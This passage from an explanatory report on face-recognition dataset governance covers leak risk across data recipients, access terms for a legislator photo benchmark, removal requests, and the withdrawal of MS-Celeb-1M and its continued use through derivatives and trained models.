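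The UK government asked the charity to pause access until it had a technical way to prevent such downloads. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that the closure lasted about half a year and that the charity will vet researchers and institutions more thoroughly. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* describes a staged reopening.

### How the chance of a leak grows

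Even careful recipients add up to a substantial risk. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the data, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 200 recipients and a 0.5% chance each, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows how the result changes.

| Recipients | 0.1% chance each | 0.5% chance each | 2% chance each |
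|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Nobody knows the value of *p* for face datasets. Three known cases among UK Biobank's several thousand projects would suggest 0.1% or less per project, but that estimate excludes the accidental postings on GitHub and any unnoticed leaks. The charity's monitoring had missed all three listings.

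The risk of a leak also depends on how many people at each institution have access. If 200 institutions each give five people access, and each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking the dataset, there are 1,000 recipients and a leak is almost certain. The risk also grows the longer recipients keep their copies. If 0.5% is the risk per year, 200 recipients who keep their copies for three years have a 95% chance of at least one leak. Deleting the copies after one year lowers this to 63%, provided that people really delete them.

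Recipients' risks of a leak aren't fully independent, since several may use the same insecure storage service. For the same average risk, shared weaknesses make at least one leak less likely but several leaks together more likely. This offers little reassurance for photographs, because a single public copy may be enough to cause the harm.

### Whether applicants get the data

Restricted access can also fail because data holders don't answer requests. In 2022 Mirko Gabelica, Ružica Bojčić and Livia Puljak reported on 1,792 biomedical articles whose authors had said they would share their data. When the researchers wrote to all of these authors to ask for it, about 14% replied and about 7% provided the data.

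Data also gets harder to obtain with age. In 2014 Timothy Vines and colleagues requested data from 516 biology papers that were two to 22 years old. When authors reported what had happened to their data, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% for each year of the paper's age.

Neither study covered face datasets, whose creators may respond more often because they built the data for others to use and may already have a form and a download server. But Notre Dame, the University of Nigeria and the RECOD lab all direct requests to a named professor or a laboratory address, so requests may go unanswered after somebody retires. Creators should name an office that will take over requests, promise a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days, and publish how many requests they receive and approve.

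### Three objections

Critics fairly object that nobody can verify a stated purpose. A company that applies to audit a face recogniser could train one instead, and if it never publishes the result, the dataset's creators will probably never find out. Annual reports help them identify honest people whose projects have moved away from the stated purpose more easily than liars. A stated purpose still gives the creators clear grounds for ending access when they discover another use. Where the risk is serious, they should keep the data in an environment where they can see what people do with it, rather than rely on promises.

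Restricted access also favours large institutions. Notre Dame says the licensee's legal staff should review its agreement, which is easy for a big university and hard for a small charity or a freelance journalist. A rule that only academics may apply would exclude some of the people most likely to expose a biased product. Creators can let a sponsor, such as a university department, take responsibility for an independent auditor, and can offer everyone else free testing on their server. They should judge applicants by their plans and security rather than the size of their employer.

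Restricted access also makes replication harder. A second team may wait months for approval, or the creators may refuse to help anyone who might contradict them. When UK Biobank suspended its platform, analyses in progress stopped and researchers worried about missing thesis deadlines. An independent reviewer and an appeals process would help with unfair refusals, and an open subset of the data would let anyone check at least part of a result. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warns that treating every researcher as a risk would stifle science, but considers a secure platform a reasonable compromise.

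Staff time is also a limit. UK Biobank estimated that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it has been developing an automated system. A face dataset used by 20 research groups would need only a tiny fraction of that, but someone would still have to check outputs every week for years.

### Terms for the legislator dataset

The Berlin institute could attach conditions to the open download of the 555 consenting legislators' photographs, but it would have little chance of enforcing them, and it should state this in its letters asking for consent.

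The other 1,295 legislators account for about 60,200 photographs. Researchers for whom testing on the institute's server isn't enough could work in a secure environment under the following terms, if the institute has a legal basis for giving them access:

1. Users may examine the photographs only to study the errors of the recognisers named in the application. Any other use needs a new application.
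2. Each user must have a personal login and may not share it. The institution must report within two working days when a user leaves.
3. Users may not take photographs, embeddings or labels for individual people out of the environment. The institute will check every file before releasing it.
4. Users may compare the photographs with one another, but may not use them to identify anyone in other pictures or videos.
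5. Users may compare error rates between groups using the labels provided. They may not infer anyone's ethnicity, religion, political views, sexual orientation or health.
6. Users may not train or adapt any model on the photographs, including an image generator.
7. Publications may show only legislators who have agreed in writing to appear in them.
8. When a legislator asks to be removed, users must delete any notes about that person within 14 days of being told and confirm this in writing.
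9. Access ends after 12 months. To renew it, the institution must submit a report and a list of publications.
10. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The institute may suspend access at once, and may exclude the whole institution after a serious breach. Legislators may enforce terms 3 to 7 themselves.

An authorised official should sign for the institution, and each user should also sign, because the UK Biobank cases began with individuals. Software that labels speakers in debates would need an exception to term 4, limited to official parliamentary recordings.

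The number of users matters as much as the wording. If each user had a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, twenty groups with five users each would have a 39% chance of at least one leak. With two users per group, the chance would be 18%. The institute should therefore limit each group to two users and ask for a reason before adding a third.

The secure environment can't stop someone from photographing the screen. Copying all 60,200 pictures this way would take about 84 hours at five seconds each, and the institute might notice. But copying one legislator's 46 pictures would take about four minutes, so the institute should log which people each user views and look into any user who keeps returning to the same person.

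## After release: removal requests, copies and withdrawal

After the release, people may ask to have their images removed from the dataset, and the creators may have to withdraw all of it. The creators can easily delete images from their own computers, but it is much harder to get them deleted from copies that other people have downloaded.

### How a removal request should work

People can't ask for removal unless they know they are in the dataset. Personal letters are enough to notify a few thousand legislators, but a collection as large as MS-Celeb-1M needs a page where anyone can search for a name. Microsoft gave researchers a list of the names. A critic, Harvey, helped some of the people on it find out they were included by publishing, in *Microsoft Celeb*, the names of the 798 journalists he had found and the number of photographs of each. A search by face would be a bad alternative,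 because visitors would have to upload another photograph and anyone could use the page to identify a stranger.

The creators then need to check who is asking without collecting more biometric data. A selfie would give them another face to compare, and a passport scan would give them a photograph and a document number. A removal code printed in each letter is a better check. A legislator who has lost the letter can write from an official address, or the creators can ring the office listed on the parliament's website.

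A light identity check is enough for removal requests because a false request does little harm. The dataset loses about 46 photographs, which the creators can restore if the real legislator objects. Someone who asks for a copy of their data should face a stricter check, since a mistake would send personal information to a stranger.

Once the creators accept a removal request, they should delete the person's photographs, labels, embeddings and individual test results. They should keep the name on a "do not collect" list, or the next update could add the person again. The GDPR generally gives them one month to respond to a request. It also requires them to notify everyone who received the data that it has been deleted, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

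The creators can notify recipients of a removal request only if they know who the recipients are. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) recommends that users register before downloading, as they do for the image collection ImageNet. The notice should give the identity number and the file names, but not the reason for the request.

Some conferences now ask about removal before they publish a paper. In its ethics guidelines, the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) asks authors who collect data about people what mechanism guarantees a person's right to be removed.

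### Keeping test results comparable

A benchmark is most useful when everyone tests on the same pictures, so each removal makes new results slightly harder to compare with old ones. Version numbers help. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) recommends a new number whenever a file changes, with a note of what changed and why. It gives the example of Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. Several versions with different measurements circulated for years without version numbers, so many published results on Iris may not be comparable.

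Releasing a new version of a dataset doesn't make people stop using the old one. Longjohn and colleagues give the example of a German credit dataset from 1994 with wrongly described categories. A researcher donated a corrected version in 2019, but the faulty one has remained in wide use. Creators who remove a person from a dataset should therefore stop distributing the earlier version, although software developers normally keep old versions available.

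The effect of removals on a score is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the share of test pairs that the creators remove, *B* the software's accuracy on those pairs and *A*′ its accuracy on the rest. The old score was

*A* = (1 − *r*)*A*′ + *rB*

so the score changes by

*A*′ − *A* = *r*(*A*′ − *B*)

Suppose 37 of the 1,850 legislators are removed from the dataset, along with 2% of the pairs. If the software was right on 95% of the removed pairs and 99% of the others, its score rises by 0.02 × 4, or 0.08 percentage points. Removing 2% of the pairs can never change the score by more than two percentage points.

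A difference of 0.08 points can matter on an easy test. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compares face recognisers on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where all score between 99.80% and 99.85%. The test has 6,000 pairs, so the best and worst differ by three pairs. Removals can change scores much more for small groups, such as the 17 minority legislators with ethnicity labels.

The creators can avoid most of the problem by saving each recogniser's result for every pair. If someone leaves, the creators can delete that person's pairs and recalculate all the old scores, so every recogniser is again measured on the same people. They can also hold back spare photographs as replacements, as *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* suggests, although new people would need the same letters as everyone else.

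Releasing a new version can also compromise privacy, because anyone who has the old one can compare the two and see who was removed. Combining several removals in one release makes this less revealing, but the creators shouldn't delay a request for months to get a larger batch.

### How Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M

Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, its collection of about 10 million web photographs, in spring 2019. By then many companies had used it. *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy* (Roberts, 2019) lists IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii, citing a *Financial Times* review of research papers. SenseTime and Megvii supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs.

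Harvey confirmed and mapped more than 100 papers that used the dataset. In one, researchers at Microsoft's Asian laboratory and China's military-controlled National University of Defense Technology worked on estimating lighting from faces. In another, SenseTime researchers developed software to infer race and features such as nose size.

Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that the site was for academic purposes and had been run by an employee who had since left, and also that "the research challenge is over". Neither explanation mentioned privacy, and the dataset's website didn't explain the removal. Peng and colleagues still treat the removal as a response to ethical concerns, because it came days after the second of two critical reports. That is a reasonable inference, since creators don't usually delete a dataset just because a competition has ended.

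Copies were soon easy to find. In June 2019 the dataset appeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers. By 10 June, people had downloaded it 44 times and computers in at least nine countries were sharing it. That October, a competition at a major computer vision conference, with prize money from Huawei and DeepGlint, offered a 25-gigabyte download of cropped faces from the dataset.

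Microsoft's own researchers also kept using MS-Celeb-1M after the company closed the dataset's website. In November 2019 they published a paper on recognising facial movements, for which they had trained software on the dataset, and they put a smaller version of it on GitHub.

### What researchers used after the withdrawal

Peng and colleagues measured how much difference the withdrawal made. They studied MS-Celeb-1M, Labeled Faces in the Wild and DukeMTMC, a video dataset that Duke University researchers withdrew at about the same time. In December 2020 they collected the papers that cited each dataset or its known derivatives, meaning datasets and trained models made from it. They sampled 20% of the papers for each dataset, up to 400. One member of the team read all 946 sampled papers and recorded what data each had used.

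The table shows how papers published in 2020 used the two withdrawn datasets.

| What the researchers used | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| A dataset made from it | 17 | 72 |
| A model trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Total uses | 54 | 73 |

The sample covers a fifth of the papers, so there were probably about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC that year. About 80% of the MS-Celeb-1M uses didn't involve the original dataset, so they could have continued even if every copy of it had been deleted.

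Some of these researchers may have started before the withdrawal or never heard about it, so the figures don't show how many knowingly ignored it. The figures probably undercount total use, because Peng and colleagues couldn't find every derivative and looked only at published research. An earlier count by the same group, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, at least 116 of which used derivatives.

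Peng and colleagues also examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets and judged that 21 made new and ethically questionable uses possible. One of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, contains cropped pictures of pedestrians for software that recognises the same person on different cameras. Its makers could apparently produce it automatically from the original videos and annotations, which is much cheaper than filming and labelling people again.

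Seven derivatives added labels about people. Four included gender, three included race or ethnicity, and two included other attributes such as "attractiveness". So even if a dataset's creators leave out ethnicity for good reasons, somebody else may add it. For Racial Faces in the Wild, researchers ran photographs from MS-Celeb-1M through Megvii's software and used its estimates to sort people into four racial groups.

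### How the risks of Labeled Faces in the Wild changed

A dataset can become riskier even if nobody changes its files. Labeled Faces in the Wild came out in 2007, without a licence, as a set of Yahoo News photographs for studying face recognition outside the laboratory. In 2010 the best software correctly judged 84.5% of the pairs of photographs in its test, which was too unreliable for most products. By 2021 the best result was 99.9%.

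Companies became much more interested in the dataset as the software improved, and began using what had been a test for researchers to advertise their products. Peng and colleagues used archived copies of the dataset's website to work out when each result was added. Commercial systems accounted for 3 of the 38 results from before 2014 and 41 of the 49 from after 2016.

In 2007 the creators called their collection of photographs diverse because earlier collections mostly showed people in laboratories. In 2019 they added a disclaimer that it represents many demographic groups poorly and that nobody should use it to conclude that software is fit for commercial use. The disclaimer has no legal force, and Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems that still advertised their scores on the collection.

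During the COVID-19 pandemic, which the dataset's creators could hardly have predicted, other researchers made derivatives by adding artificial face masks to the photographs. They used these to develop software that recognises people with covered faces. Such software can also identify protesters who cover their faces to avoid being recognised.

The creators took 12 years to add their warning. With a yearly review, they would have noticed the change sooner, especially if they had agreed in advance to reconsider the terms once most new results came from companies.

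### Withdrawn photographs in 2026

Researchers still build on withdrawn datasets. UTILFACE, the benchmark for de-identification methods that Wei and colleagues released in October 2026, draws on four collections. They include MS1MV2, a cleaned version of the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, and MegaFace, which the University of Washington stopped distributing in 2020. The main text of the paper doesn't mention either withdrawal. Withdrawn photographs are an awkward choice for a benchmark that measures how well software protects privacy.

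Babnik and colleagues are more open about the problem, stating that MS-Celeb-1M has been withdrawn, declining to redistribute it and encouraging the use of alternatives. They nevertheless trained recognisers on two of its derivatives, to compare fairly with earlier work, and committed to releasing trained models. If these include the recognisers trained on those derivatives, the withdrawn photographs will keep influencing new software even though the images themselves are not shared.

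The researchers' results suggest that the withdrawn data has no technical advantage. The table shows their method's accuracy after training on each collection. TinyFace contains very small faces, and DroneSURF contains drone footage.

| Training data | Labeled Faces in the Wild | TinyFace, right person first | DroneSURF, right person first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS1MV2 | 99.82% | 69.07% | 65.20% |
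| MS1MV3 | 99.83% | 69.88% | 68.68% |
| WebFace4M | 99.85% | 73.31% | 75.06% |

WebFace4M, which has no connection with Microsoft's release, did best on all three tests. It includes more than twice as many people as either of the others, which may explain the difference. However, fewer researchers have published results with it. On the main benchmarks, Babnik and colleagues could compare their method with 11 others trained on MS1MV2, but with only two trained on WebFace4M. WebFace4M also consists of photographs from the web, so switching to it avoids withdrawn data but does not solve the problem of consent.

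### What conferences and repositories require

CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences, has offered advice on withdrawn datasets since 8 November 2021, according to its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2021). For 2026, CVPR tells reviewers that using a withdrawn dataset isn't by itself a reason to reject a paper but calls for very close scrutiny. Reviewers should flag the paper and ask whether the authors had a compelling reason to use the dataset and whether they could have used something else. The advice names MS-Celeb-1M.

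The conference also forbids reviewers from requiring comparisons on withdrawn data. This may be its most useful rule, because authors would otherwise have to choose between avoiding the data and satisfying a reviewer who wants the usual results. Kellenberger's help page for conference authors, *About Datasets*, recommends leaving the data out and explaining that this limits some comparisons.

The rules are stricter for DukeMTMC-ReID. The 2026 ethics guidelines of both CVPR and ECCV say that authors should not use it, and give it as an example of data that its creators have discredited. Microsoft never discredited MS-Celeb-1M. A dataset can therefore face weaker rules if its withdrawal is vague.

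These policies restrict authors little, since they can justify almost any use of a once-popular dataset as "fair comparison". Conferences could instead ask authors to put results from such datasets in an appendix and base their main claims on other data. Conferences also have no power over a company that uses the photographs and publishes nothing.

Data repositories usually try to keep everything available. EDI's *Deprecating a Data Package* describes the policy of a repository for environmental data. The repository puts a prominent notice on a withdrawn package and removes it from search results, but anyone with a direct link can still open it. It deletes data completely only in extreme circumstances. This policy is sensible for environmental data, but a repository that holds pictures of faces should delete the pictures and keep the notice and documentation.

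Most face datasets haven't been in a repository. Peng and colleagues looked at 38 datasets and found that none was in a shared repository or had a permanent identifier, such as the DOI that most journal articles have. They couldn't find three of the datasets anywhere. When a dataset's website closes, the licence and any warnings posted there disappear, but copies of the dataset remain.

Sometimes nobody is left to withdraw a dataset. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations should be able to declare an abandoned benchmark unfit for use and keep public lists of these decisions. These bodies couldn't delete existing copies, but conferences could consult their lists.

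### What a withdrawal notice should contain

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compares how creators withdrew or corrected six datasets. The creators of three of them, MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and a collection of videos of transgender people, gave no reason on the datasets' websites. DukeMTMC's lead creator apologised in the university's student newspaper, where few users would have seen it. Shortly after the *New York Times* reported that MegaFace might violate Illinois law, its website said that the project had met its goals and that maintaining it was a burden.

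Only the Tiny Images team asked people to stop using its dataset, a collection of 80 million small pictures with many offensive labels, and to delete their copies. Even after that notice, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular benchmarks made from the same material, remained in use.

Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard report for withdrawing a dataset, which *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) summarises. The report should include the reasons for the removal, how it will work, how the creators will limit any negative effects, a timeline, a way to appeal and the rules for any access afterwards. Luccioni and colleagues would usually restrict that access to research, legal or historical purposes. The report should also include a request for future authors to confirm that they aren't using a withdrawn version.

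Access to a dataset after it has been withdrawn needs a good reason. Critics of image datasets argue that if a dataset has shaped software people use every day, someone should still be able to study it. Keeping a single copy in a secure environment would allow this without leaving the photographs in circulation.

The notice should also name known derivatives and trained models, because most later use of the dataset is through them. It should not link to them, because links would help readers find surviving copies. The creators should also ask distributors of derivatives to display the notice.

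For the legislator dataset, a notice after a leak might read:

> We withdrew all versions of this dataset on 1 March 2029 because a user leaked photographs of 40 legislators. Do not use it for research, training or products. Delete your copies, including cropped faces, embeddings and labels, and stop sharing any dataset or model made from them. If your paper is under review, tell the editor and remove all pictures of legislators from the paper. We will keep one encrypted copy until 1 March 2031 for legal claims. Write to the data office to appeal or to report a copy.

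Even a clear notice won't reach everyone. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined a similar problem with retracted scientific papers. Of 397 papers, 212 (53%) were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction, although the database used for the count marked nearly all of them as retracted. Some of those citations may criticize the paper or discuss its retraction, so the share of papers that later authors relied on is probably lower.

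### Whether trained models can be recalled

Deleting a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. After Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, Peng and colleagues found 20 GitHub repositories that still offered models trained on it.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off and replace it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. Once people have downloaded a model, recalling it is as hard as recalling the pictures, because a regulator can act against a company it knows about but not against everyone who has a copy.

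A developer can also retrain the model without the photographs of the person who objected. This is the most reliable way to remove the photographs' influence, but it can be very expensive. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust the existing model. It is difficult to prove that these methods have removed everything the model learned from the photographs.

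Retraining a recogniser without one legislator's images would protect her only slightly, because in Dulhanty and Wong's experiment the software recognised people outside its training data almost as well as people in it. Deleting her from the galleries that recognisers search would protect her much more. But the purpose of an image generator fine-tuned on her face is to depict her, so the dataset's creators should ask for its removal immediately.

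### The plan for the legislator dataset

The Berlin institute openly publishes the photographs of the 555 legislators who consented. It keeps those of the other 1,295 on its own computers, for testing on its server and for approved users of its secure environment. It can therefore delete every copy of a restricted photograph, except any that a user has leaked. To remove an openly published photograph completely, it needs everyone who downloaded the photograph to delete their copies too.

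Legislators should be able to remove everything, a single photograph or only a label such as ethnicity. The institute should follow the same timetable for each request:

| Time since the request | What the institute does |
|---|---|
| 2 working days | Replies and blocks the material on its server and in the secure environment |
| 7 days | Confirms the request through the code in the letter or the legislator's office |
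| 14 days | Deletes the material and related test results, and tells approved users to delete their notes |
| 30 days | Publishes a new open version if needed, emails everyone who downloaded the old one, and reports back to the legislator |

People who download the open photographs should have to give an email address so that the institute can send them removal requests. If 300 people downloaded the photographs and 80% deleted a legislator's pictures when asked, 60 copies would remain, plus any that people had passed on without telling the institute. The institute should explain in the letters asking for consent that no later procedure can fully reverse an open release.

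The identity numbers in the open version should never change, and the institute should ask anyone who makes a derivative dataset to keep them. The maker can then find and delete the right person's images, even years later. The institute should also put the documentation in a repository with a permanent identifier, so that readers who follow a citation in an old paper will see any withdrawal notice.

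The dataset will need some changes even if nobody complains, because some legislators will return to private life. Once a year, the institute should remove those who did so at least one parliamentary term ago, following the rule the creators used at the start. It should also search for unauthorised copies and derivatives, and check whether new technology has made the photographs more dangerous.

The institute should withdraw the restricted photographs if a court or regulator finds that it has no legal basis for them, or if a serious leak shows that it can't protect them. It should also withdraw them if most recognisers reach almost perfect scores, since researchers would then learn little from the test and the legislators would still bear the risk. It should withdraw the open photographs if the people shown face a new danger.

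Someone has to handle removal requests for as long as the institute offers the data. The institute should assign this work to an office, set aside money for it and agree on a successor in case the project closes. If no successor will take on the requests, the institute should withdraw the dataset while it still has staff to notify users.
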